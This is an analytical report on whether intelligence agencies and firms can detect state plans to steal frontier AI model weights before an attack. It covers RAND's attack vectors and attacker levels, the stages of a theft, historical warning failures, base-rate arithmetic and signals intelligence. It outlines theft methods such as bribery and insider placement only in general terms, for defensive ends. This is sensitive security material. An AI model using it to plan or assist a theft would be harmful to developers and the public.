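# Detecting plans to steal AI model weights before an attack: intelligence methods, open-source indicators and their limits

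## Model weights, the stages of a theft, and what counts as intent

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips, and stores them in files. Anyone who copies those files has a working copy of the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet, so customers can use the models without having the weights. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

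Governments and AI companies both worry that foreign states will steal private model weights, and most work on the problem concerns keeping intruders out or finding them once they are in. An intelligence agency or private security firm might be able to intervene earlier, by learning that a state is planning the theft before anyone touches the company's systems. For the agencies this is counterintelligence, which means discovering and stopping foreign spying. They can use human sources and signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications or from access to an adversary's computers. Private firms have no lawful equivalent of signals intelligence, but they can use open-source intelligence, which is material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as tenders, job adverts, company records and published leaks.

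### What a thief gets

Model weights attract thieves largely because developing a model costs far more than using a finished one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than models with published weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. Newer models have long overtaken those two, so the figures are now useful only for showing the size of the gap.

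According to RAND, besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure the developer fixed before training. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. According to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost in some cases, but not all. If the theft succeeds, the developer also can't monitor requests to the stolen copy or cut off its users.

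In distillation, a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which copies some of the model's abilities without taking its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale. RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking weights because its scope includes mimicking a model as well as copying it. For early warning, it is better to treat distillation and weight theft separately. Distillation requires customer accounts and a great many queries, so an analyst looking for it will read usage records, which contain little about a plan to break in or bribe an engineer.

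A state might also try to steal a lab's algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these as the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stolen weights give the thief one model that is ready to run. A thief with enough chips, data and engineers can apply a stolen training method to every model it builds afterwards. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

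Model weights and ideas differ most in size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and the company can keep them on a few guarded servers. An important idea may be short enough for someone to learn it by overhearing a phone call.

### RAND's framework and what later work added

The usual threat model for weight theft comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and compiled 38 attack vectors. These are methods that help an attacker reach the weights and exfiltrate them, which means copying them out of an organisation's systems without permission. The vectors fall into nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that the company has failed to update or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others involve suppliers, hidden devices,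 bribery, extortion, placing a job candidate or, at the extreme, military takeover.

RAND then sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
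| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group, standard operation | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

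Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these capacities. A system at SL3, for instance, can likely stop an OC3 attacker. RAND makes a weaker claim for an SL5 system, which it says "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

The experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each kind of attacker against an average technology company with only basic defences. They rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for the three lower levels but feasible for states. These scores are a rough average of opinion. The experts agreed much more closely about amateurs and criminals than about OC4 and OC5, so the framework is least reliable for the attackers at issue here.

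RAND's capacity levels suggest how much of an attacker's preparation might be detectable, although RAND did not set out to explore this. An operation with a thousand people and several years behind it has a lot of activity to hide before entry, but the state running it is also the best at hiding. An insider who already has access may need no budget, servers or accomplices, and can leave almost nothing to find in advance. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so evidence that a state group is preparing an operation is far from enough to show that it is preparing to steal weights.

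Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to ideas in 2026. After a workshop with 20 experts, they listed 44 vectors, most carried over and six new, and defined five insight security levels on top of the weight levels. The new vectors include drawing information out of staff in conversation, risks from former employees, and surveillance inside and outside the building. The participants ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat category. They judged several vectors feasible even for an amateur, because those depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

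An arrest in October 2026 illustrates the difference in targets. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room about two days after someone installed it. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with intercepting oral communications, which remains an allegation. Meetings in that room dealt with research, product plans and strategy, so a recorder there could collect ideas, and perhaps details useful to a later theft, but it could not copy the weights.

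Developers' record on security since 2024 is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. If that is right, a warning before an attack would be worth more to AI developers than to a company with reliable defences.

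### The stages of a theft

RAND's vectors cover only the actions that directly advance an attacker towards the weights. RAND places them within a longer sequence that security specialists call the cyber kill chain. Before those actions, someone in a government has to want the weights, and someone has to give the order. The table outlines a state operation in general terms, including those earlier steps.

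| Stage | What happens | Trace it may leave | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Officials conclude that the state lacks an AI capability and needs it | Strategy papers, speeches, budgets; internal memoranda | Anyone, for published papers; intelligence agencies, for internal ones |
| Tasking | A service or contractor receives the job of taking a particular company's weights | Orders, contracts, payments, staff assignments | Agencies with intercepts or a human source; outsiders only after a leak |
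| Target research | Operators study the company's staff, suppliers, buildings and networks | False profiles on networking sites, purchases of personal data, scans of servers | The company, its staff, networking sites, security firms |
| Recruitment or infrastructure | Operators approach an employee or place an applicant; or they rent servers, register web addresses and obtain hacking tools | Messages, meetings, money, travel; registration and hosting records | Staff who report an approach, counterintelligence services; hosting companies, security firms |
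| Entry | An intruder gets into the systems, or an insider misuses existing access | Odd logins, malicious software, security alerts | The company, its cloud provider, hired investigators |
| Copying | Someone moves the weights out over a network or on a storage device | Unusual reading of the weight files, large outgoing transfers, missing hardware | The company, its cloud and network providers |
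| Use | The state runs the model, modifies it or studies it | An unexplained jump in ability, outputs that resemble the original, internal discussion | The original developer, if it can test the copy; intelligence agencies |

Advance detection means detection in the first four rows. From entry onwards, the defender is looking for an intruder, and the relevant measure is dwell time, the time between entry and discovery. Different organisations also see different stages. A company cannot see the tasking, which takes place in another country's offices, while an intelligence agency may see the tasking but have no access to the company's login records.

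Real operations need not follow the order of the table. An employee acting alone may copy the files and look for a buyer afterwards, so the copying comes before any state has made a decision. An intelligence service that broke into a cloud provider years ago for other reasons can use that access against an AI company after one new instruction. RAND notes that states build tools and infrastructure once and use them many times, so a further operation may need little new spending. It may also need little new preparation, which can leave the third and fourth rows nearly empty.

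Terabytes are hard to move unnoticed, and RAND treats the files' large size as making theft easier to monitor or prevent. But this helps the defender only at the sixth stage, copying, when the intruder has already reached the weights.

### Standing interest, formed plan, preparation

The statement that a state "intends" to steal weights can mean different things. A standing interest is a state's lasting wish to have a technology, without a decision to steal it from a particular target. A formed plan is a decision to take particular weights from a particular organisation, with people or money assigned. Preparation covers the steps, such as researching staff or setting up servers, that carry out the plan before anyone enters the target's systems.

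These correspond loosely to two levels of warning. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of attack is likely, and a well-documented standing interest can support it. Tactical warning covers who will attack what, when and how, and normally requires evidence of a formed plan or of preparation.

Analysts rarely see the decision to steal, so they have to work from indicators, which are observable events that are more likely when someone is planning a theft than when nobody is. An indicator's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears when there is a plan than when there isn't. How useful it is in practice also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases the analyst watches that involve a real plan.

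Suppose a science ministry publishes a five-year plan that names frontier AI as a national priority. (This case and the two after it are invented.) The plan shows only a standing interest in AI. It assigns no money to theft and names no target, and governments that would never steal weights publish such plans too. If nine in ten states that were planning to steal weights had published one, and eight in ten of the other states had too, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, so the document should hardly change an analyst's mind. It might still help analysts decide which countries to watch.

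Now suppose that a contractor accepts money to map the staff of one AI lab, recording who works on which team, who has access to what, and who has debts or family abroad. This is far more specific, because there is a target and someone has assigned people and money to it. But the definition of a formed plan also requires a decision to take the weights, which the contract alone does not show. Recruitment agencies and rival companies also map staff, although they have less reason to ask about debts. Even if the client is an intelligence service, it may want research ideas or a long-term source rather than the weights. The contract is a strong indicator of preparation for something. It would become evidence of a plan to steal weights if, for example, the client told the contractor to find out who could reach the servers that store them, or if an intercepted order named the files.

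A scan of the lab's servers looks more like an attack than either of these but usually tells the analyst less. Scanning means sending automated requests to machines on the internet to learn what software they run. Criminals and security researchers do it constantly, mostly without choosing a target, so even a lab with no state enemies would find scans in its records every day. The likelihood ratio of a single scan is therefore close to 1. The ratio rises if the scan comes from servers that investigators have tied to a state group, and rises further if the scan concentrates on systems near the weights. Even then, the lab would have a reason to check its defences that week but would not know whether a plan existed.

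The contractor and the scan both show that the definitions are awkward to apply. An activity counts as preparation only if there is a plan behind it, but an observer sees the activity first and has to infer the plan. Some thefts also have no plan to infer. An intelligence service that collects whatever it can from technology companies may find weights in a network it entered for other purposes, and take them. Before it entered, the most anyone could have found was a standing interest and a general habit of intrusion.

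### The public record

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Some weights had already leaked, however. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the strongest at the time. It cited news reports from 2023 and 2024 about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither is a known case of state theft.

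As of December 2026, the finding needs a qualification. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the earlier one affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, explicitly lists unfinished model weights among the data involved. It is less clear whether the attackers kept a copy. 杨 describes unlawful access, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes stolen AI-related data.

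It is therefore no longer safe to say that nobody has ever stolen model weights, though there still appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights by a state. Greig describes the Fireworks attackers as a well-known criminal group seeking money, and the unfinished models belonged to customers. According to 杨, the group wanted access tokens it could resell, which are digital keys that let a user run models at someone else's expense. On that account, the group took the weights incidentally, and an analyst who had searched beforehand for a plan to steal them would have found none.

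A state may have stolen model weights even though no such case is public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most sophisticated intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A theft in 2025 could easily be unknown today, even to its victim. An agency that learned of a plan from an intercept or a source would also have good reason not to announce it. No public record documents anyone detecting in advance a plan to steal frontier weights, so evidence on whether such plans can be detected has to come mostly from other kinds of espionage.

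## What theory says about inferring an adversary's plans

The theory of warning comes mostly from the study of surprise military attacks, especially the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government for about 25 years, wrote the original, classified version of *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) in the early 1970s to train analysts. Some of the theory applies less well to stealing a file than to invading a country, but the reasoning about evidence is much the same.

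In a 1958 article, *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, the political scientist J. David Singer described the threat a state perceives as an opponent's estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, so if either is zero, the state perceives no threat. Proctor (2024) still lists capability and intent among the core themes of the warning literature. There is rarely doubt that the leading cyber powers could attempt to steal model weights, so analysts mostly need to know whether one of them intends to.

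Under an old military rule, intelligence officers estimate only what an enemy can do, because nobody can know what the enemy intends. Grabo accepts this for a commander in the field but rejects it for national intelligence. Capabilities are often hard to estimate too. Most US estimates of the Chinese forces in Manchuria in late 1950 were probably half the true number or less. Analysts also judge intentions every day without noticing, for example when they see no need to report that China is unlikely to attack the islands off its coast. A large build-up of forces is often the best single evidence of intent, because states rarely go to that expense without expecting to use the forces. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could tell from the forces gathering in Britain that an invasion was coming.

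The argument from build-ups carries over badly to weight theft. An invasion force is expensive and has few other uses, whereas a state's hacking units have plenty of other work. Their size and skill reveal little about whether they plan to rob a particular AI company. An analyst has to rely on smaller, more specific indicators, and the case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Planning a theft involves steps that leave traces.
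2. Someone collects those traces.
3. The traces differ enough from innocent activity for an analyst to recognise them.
4. Someone with the power to act believes the warning in time.

Warning fails if any of these four premises fails. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* sets out a similar four-part chain from the scholar Thomas Mahnken, which starts with an enemy action that intelligence agencies either collect or miss. Warning can be unlikely even when each premise is likely to hold. If each held in seven cases out of ten (an invented figure), independently of the others, all four would hold in only about a quarter of cases.

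### Whether planning leaves traces

From about 1948, US agencies drew up lists of steps that the Soviet Union might take before going to war. The lists were long and specific, and a single heading such as mobilising manpower might have a dozen items under it. Grabo calls each expected step an indicator, and calls evidence that the step is happening an indication. CIA's *Combating Surprise* describes a newer, similar technique in which analysts work out the pathway of steps or conditions that would lead to an event.

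This works for armies because, according to Grabo, any state that attacks must at least supply its forces, move or alert them, and issue the order. Security firms have borrowed the method for computer attacks. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a blog post from the security company Recorded Future, Wetzel (2016) applies indicators to attack preparation and calls anticipating surprises the primary function of threat intelligence. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so the post is weak evidence that the method works.

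A weight theft may have very few unavoidable steps, particularly if the thief is an insider or a state that already has access. Such steps are much more likely in a theft that requires new recruits or new infrastructure. Even then, the attacker can choose between many methods, so any given attacker will skip most of the steps on a list that covers them all.

The list is also hard to write. Grabo's analysts drew on logic, long precedent, what they knew of an adversary's military doctrine, and its behavior in recent crises. They found crises that ended in fighting the most useful, because in other crises nobody could be sure which events had been preparations. They refined their lists considerably after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Anyone writing a list for frontier weights has no such case to learn from and has to reason largely from what a thief would need.

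### Whether anyone collects them

Grabo expected collectors to miss most of what happened. On her account, even a large national mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and the best collection system will observe fewer still. The steps just before the attack are among the hardest to detect.

An agency's existing beliefs also affect what it collects. Before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States had collected too little intelligence on the North, mainly because officials did not expect an attack. An agency that considered weight theft unlikely could similarly assign few people to look for signs of it, find little, and take the lack of evidence as confirmation.

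Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody puts it together. During the build-up to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one group of US analysts worked on the Soviet Union and Berlin, and another on Latin America. Grabo recounts that the two groups worked largely independently almost until the missiles turned up, and mostly missed the connection between Soviet expectations over Berlin and events in Cuba. Those analysts worked for the same government, but the evidence of a planned weight theft might be split between an engineer who received an odd job offer, a hosting company that rented out a server, and an intelligence agency that intercepted a payment. None of them would have much reason to raise an alarm from their own piece of evidence.

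### Whether the traces stand out

The usual terms for this problem, signals and noise, come from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Signals are evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. Wohlstetter found that US officials had plenty of signals before the attack, but they also had evidence pointing to other targets and dangers. The right signals became easy to pick out only afterwards, when people knew what had happened.

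A related idea in international relations, which Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) sets out before testing it, is that observers should change their minds about a state's intentions only when it does something expensive or risky. A state with harmless intentions could take a cheap, safe action as easily as a hostile state could, so observers should learn nothing from it. This helps explain why a published AI strategy is a weak indicator and a contract to map one lab's staff, which costs money and risks exposure, is a much stronger one.

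Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship between an indicator and the probability of a plan. The chance that an organisation both has a plan and shows the indicator can be written in two ways: the chance of a plan times the chance of the indicator given a plan, or the chance of the indicator times the chance of a plan given the indicator. Setting these equal and dividing by the overall chance of the indicator gives:

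P(plan | indicator) = P(plan) × P(indicator | plan) ÷ [P(plan) × P(indicator | plan) + P(no plan) × P(indicator | no plan)]

The problem comes from the second term in the square brackets. When real plans are rare, P(no plan) is close to 1, so even at a low rate, innocent indicators can far outnumber real ones.

Suppose an agency watches 100,000 organisations, such as contractors and research institutes, and 1 in 1,000 has formed a plan to steal weights. An indicator appears in 60% of the organisations with a plan and 3% of those without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. These figures and those in the table are invented.

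| Evidence | Organisations with a plan | Organisations without one | Chance of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One indicator | 60 | 2,997 | about 2% |
| Two independent indicators | 36 | about 90 | about 29% |
| Two correlated indicators | 54 | about 1,499 | about 3.5% |

An indicator with a ratio of 20 raises the probability of a plan from 0.1% to about 2%, so about 98 of every 100 organisations that show it have no plan. A second indicator of the same strength raises the probability to 29% if it is independent of the first. The two are independent if organisations that show the first are no more likely than the rest to show the second, both among organisations with a plan and among those without one. The analyst can then multiply the ratios: 20 times 20 is 400, which turns starting odds of 1 to 999 into 400 to 999.

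Real indicators often fail this test. A recruitment agency that maps a lab's staff will probably also contact them through networking sites, for the same innocent reason. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which, among organisations already showing the first indicator, the second appears in 90% of those with a plan and 50% of those without. The second indicator's likelihood ratio is then only 1.8, and it raises the probability of a plan from 2% to 3.5%. In the extreme case, the second indicator is the same information reported again. Grabo complains of situation reports that repeated raw data from 48 hours earlier, and an analyst who counts such a repeat as confirmation will be far too confident.

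Not seeing the indicator is also evidence, though in this example it is weak, because four in ten real planners don't show it. It lowers the chance of a plan from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400, but the organisation was almost certainly innocent to begin with.

The same arithmetic applies to network security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If the alarm system caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, the share would fall to around 2%. The false alarm rate affected this share far more than the proportion of intrusions caught. Axelsson also cited studies of power stations and other plants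 suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Axelsson was writing about detecting intruders, not plans, and used assumed numbers. An analyst looking for plans is in a worse position than a security team, which can replay known intrusions and count how many its system catches. Nobody outside government has a collection of known plans to steal weights on which to test an indicator, so its likelihood ratio is a matter of judgment. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher and colleagues argue for studying false alarms as closely as real ones. Analysts could at least study the false alarms here, because there would be many of them.

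Low base rates also make it easy to look accurate. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. He rejected his worried colleagues' predictions of war every year and, by his own count, was wrong only twice.

Grabo was sceptical of putting exact numbers on warning, but saw some use in Bayes' rule because it makes analysts weigh each item against every hypothesis, including those they dislike. Experiments outside intelligence also found that it made people less timid when several pieces of evidence agreed. She reports two attempts to apply it to past crises. For the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour by mid-November, shortly before the main offensive. For the Cuban missiles, the odds moved from more than 3 to 1 against in mid-September 1962 to even in the first week of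 October, about a week before the missiles were discovered. As Grabo warns, these reconstructions probably make the method look better than it is, because an analyst looking back is under less pressure and has fewer irrelevant reports to sort through. Analysts can also disagree about the starting odds, or quietly lower their likelihood ratios when the answer makes them uncomfortable.

### How deception corrupts an indicator

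A likelihood ratio is stable only while the adversary does not know or care that someone is watching. A state that learns which indicators an agency uses can hide them when it has a plan, or produce them when it doesn't. In the invented example, if planners become careful and only 6% of them show the indicator instead of 60%, the ratio falls from 20 to 2, and the chance of a plan after seeing the indicator falls from 2% to 0.2%. The ratio also falls to 2 if decoys raise the share of organisations without a plan that show the indicator from 3% to 30%. An analyst who hasn't noticed either change will keep using the old ratio and report a probability ten times too high.

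Grabo's chapter on deception draws heavily on Barton Whaley, a historian of military surprise. Whaley concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however experienced the victim, and that a few familiar tricks keep working. Among the cases of surprise he examined, the victim misjudged the place of the attack in 72% and the time in 66%. A good deception offers a plausible wrong answer, which the victim may accept with confidence. It can succeed even when the victim has excellent sources. The Japanese navy's war plan of 5 November 1941 accurately described the coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia, but commanders passed on the orders for Pearl Harbor only by word of mouth, so a spy with a genuine copy of the plan would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

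Grabo notes that deception is routine in espionage and counterintelligence, which would include weight theft, although elaborate deception is otherwise rare in peacetime because a state that lies constantly loses the credibility its lies depend on. Analysts can probably best protect themselves by relying more on indicators that take substantial resources to fake or are hard to avoid. A state can register many decoy web addresses that resemble a lab's login page, since each costs a few dollars, but it would find it harder to spare a year of specialists' time for a bluff.

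### When a weak warning is enough

A 2% chance that an adversary is planning a theft can be enough to justify a precaution, depending on what the precaution costs and how large a loss it would avert. Suppose the precaution costs C, the theft has probability p, and the precaution would avert a loss of L if the theft is coming. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens, while not taking it costs p × L on average. Under the cost-loss rule, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C ÷ L.

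Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI company could avert a $1 billion loss by spending $2 million to move its weights to fewer, better-guarded servers. The threshold is $2 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.2%. Before any indicator appears, the probability is 0.1%, which is too low to justify the expense. After one indicator it is about 2%, ten times the threshold, so the company should pay even though the warning is probably false. With the deception described above, the probability drops to almost exactly 0.2%, and the expected benefit of moving the weights roughly equals the cost.

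The rule is sensitive to guesses about the loss. If the theft would cost the company only $100 million, the threshold rises to 2% and a single indicator is no longer clearly enough. L must also include only the loss that the precaution would avert, so if the new servers would stop only half of all attempts, the threshold doubles.

A weak warning can justify moving the weights or discreetly looking for more evidence, but an arrest or a dismissal requires much stronger evidence. If an indicator of this strength pointed to individual employees, about 49 of every 50 people it picked out would be innocent. Needless security work wastes money, but a false accusation can end the career of an engineer who gains nothing from the protection. Moving the weights also works without anyone knowing who the thief is.

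Grabo argues that officials need to respond urgently to an even chance that a country will attack, but not to an even chance that it will build a road to its border. She adds that they should sometimes act on a danger even when its probability is remote.

Defenders must also decide how long to wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must either alert a decision-maker that an attack is imminent or wait to learn more while the situation keeps changing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies for how long to wait before responding to an alarm, on the grounds that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. If a company responds too early to a suspected theft of weights, it spends some money, but if it responds after the copying has finished, it cannot get the files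 back.

### Whether anyone believes the warning

Grabo argues that a warning does not exist until it has reached the person who can act on it. The Korean War is her main example. On 3 October 1950, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene if US and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. Chinese troops were in contact with US forces by late October, and by 15 November a US interagency committee had judged a major intervention likely. The Chinese offensive came on 26 November. Nobody had ordered the US and UN advance to stop or prepared defences, so Grabo counts the episode as a failure even though the intelligence was correct.

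Betts (1978) concludes that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, people are torn over how to interpret it, and reforms made after one disaster weaken before the next. Betts attributes most major failures more to leaders dismissing correct estimates than to analysts missing the data. The usual remedies, such as assuming the worst case, also create new problems. After the surprise Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, a senior US intelligence official wanted to take the worst-case view of Romania. Grabo recalls prolonged concern about an invasion there, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops massing on the Romanian border.

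People also wait for certainty before they act. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling lists among the causes of surprise people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. The cost-loss rule partly addresses this by setting how likely an attack must be before people should act, but an executive or minister may still reject the probability estimate it relies on.

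Leaders and intelligence agencies may use different evidence to judge an adversary's intentions. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and US views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. Political leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings with the other side's leaders. Neville Chamberlain repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, and meeting Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change Reagan's mind about the Soviet Union. The agencies inferred intentions mainly from military hardware, which they had the expertise to count. In April 1938, Britain's Chiefs of Staff estimated from the pace of rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

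This study concerns states' long-term political intentions, and Yarhi-Milo did not set out to judge who was right. For weight theft, it offers only a caution. An agency might pay too much attention to things it can count, such as chips or known hacking groups, while a minister who has just had a friendly meeting about AI safety might discount a report that the other government is planning a theft. Observers can disagree even about an action that carries serious consequences for the state taking it. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Carter sharply changed his view of Soviet intentions, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not.

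### Why a lasting motive cannot date an attack

A state's standing interest in model weights is as visible in the week before a theft as in any other week, so its likelihood ratio as evidence about timing is 1. It can help an agency decide which states to watch, which raises the base rate of theft among the cases it examines. To judge that a theft is coming this month rather than next year, the agency needs evidence of a change, such as a new contract, a new team or a sudden interest in one company's suppliers.

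Even changes of that kind are better evidence that an attack is likely than of when it will happen. Grabo considers predictions of the date the least reliable part of warning. In a study she cites of 162 military operations with a set date, about 51% went ahead on schedule, about 44% were late and 5% were early. US agencies once divided their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but largely gave this up because it misled them. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting near the border since May, whereas the preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took only a few days.

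Grabo also found that in many cases evidence thins out as an attack approaches, although many people expect it to pile up. The large, visible preparations finish early, and the last steps are small and easy to hide. The final stage before a computer theft could well be even quieter. Once the operators have chosen their target and set up their servers, they may have nothing left to do but wait for an order, so an agency watching them would see activity fall just as the danger became greatest.

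Repeated warnings lose their effect, even when they come from a source as good as few agencies will ever have. By some accounts Hitler postponed the attack on Western Europe 29 times, often at the last minute. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, passed nearly every date to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, including the final one, 10 May 1940, which he passed on a week ahead. By then the Dutch had heard too many such warnings, and they did not alert their forces. Grabo prefers to warn that an attack is probable, give a range of dates if pressed, and keep the warning in force for as long as the preparations remain in place. For an AI company, this approach favours lasting improvements in security over emergency measures that staff will abandon after a quiet month.

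### Warnings that look like false alarms

A successful warning can make analysts look wrong, because the attacker may cancel the attack if the victim is ready. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who says that the intelligence service's success in such a case consists in "the falsification of its predictions".

A warning that isn't followed by an attack can do lasting damage to the credibility of the people who gave it. According to Betts, Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October of that year, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had taken the danger in May seriously and lost credibility when no war came. In October he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who discounted the threat.

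A planned weight theft would be even harder to judge afterwards. Armies that stand down are usually visible, but a hacking team that finds a lab better defended than it expected can move to another target. The lab would see nothing, just as if there had never been a plan. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the habit of sorting warnings into successes and failures. A prevented theft, for example, fits neither label without inside knowledge of the attacker.

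The paradox also makes indicators look less reliable than they are. If an agency measures an indicator by counting how often a theft followed it, each theft that a warning prevented counts as a false alarm. The indicator therefore looks worse as the agency and the companies get better at responding. Correcting the count would require evidence from an intercept, a defector or a seized document that the attacker had planned the theft and then called it off.

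## Intercepted communications and access to attackers' own networks

Signals intelligence is probably the most direct way to learn that a state has decided to steal particular weights, because it can give access to the communications and networks of the people who order the theft and those who carry it out. Most of the public evidence comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend US government networks. In the NSA's (2018) framework for describing computer attacks, an adversary sets its aims, plans campaigns, does research and develops resources before it begins any targeted operation. Most of that work happens on the adversary's own premises and networks, which an AI company cannot lawfully monitor.

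### What interception could reveal

An agency can intercept the content of calls, emails and documents. It can also collect metadata, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Or it can break into the computers that attackers work from and read what is on them.

| Evidence | What it could show about a weight theft | Stages where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
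| Content of messages | An order that names a lab or its files; a report on an engineer's debts | Requirement, tasking, recruitment | Encryption, spoken orders, code names |
| Metadata | New contact between a hacking unit and a contractor, or between an intelligence officer and a lab employee | Tasking, target research, recruitment | Innocent relationships produce similar records |
| Access to attackers' computers | Lists of targets, stolen passwords, unfinished hacking tools | Target research, infrastructure, entry, copying | Hard to get and easy to lose |

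The content of intercepted messages comes closest to proving that attackers have a plan. If an official tells a hacking unit to copy a named lab's model weights, that message is very strong evidence, because hardly anyone without such a plan would send it, except to deceive a listener.

Metadata is better at showing that something has changed than at showing why. Suppose a hacking unit starts making daily calls to a contractor it has never dealt with before, and the contractor's staff then begin looking up employees of one AI lab. A long-standing interest in AI would not explain the timing, but the records alone could not show what the unit wanted from the lab.

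Access to the attackers' computers helps both before and after they break into a target's network, because the same machine may hold a list of targets one month, control the intrusion the next, and later receive the stolen files. It may not hold the order to steal them, since operators can work from a list without knowing who ordered the theft or why.

### Preparations seen before entry

*The Digital Arms Race* (Appelbaum, Gibson and colleagues, 2015), an article in the German magazine Der Spiegel, drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a US intelligence contractor. Der Spiegel also published some of the documents, including *TUTELAGE* (NSA, 2015), a set of slides about a system that protects US Defense Department networks. According to the slides, NSA staff used to log an intrusion, analyse the records by hand and notify the victim. With TUTELAGE, they try to discover an adversary's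 tools and intentions while it is still designing its malware, and they build a countermeasure before the attack. Sensors at the edge of the military's networks then scan for matching traffic, which the system can block, slow down, redirect or alter. In February 2011 the system was operating against 28 major categories of threat.

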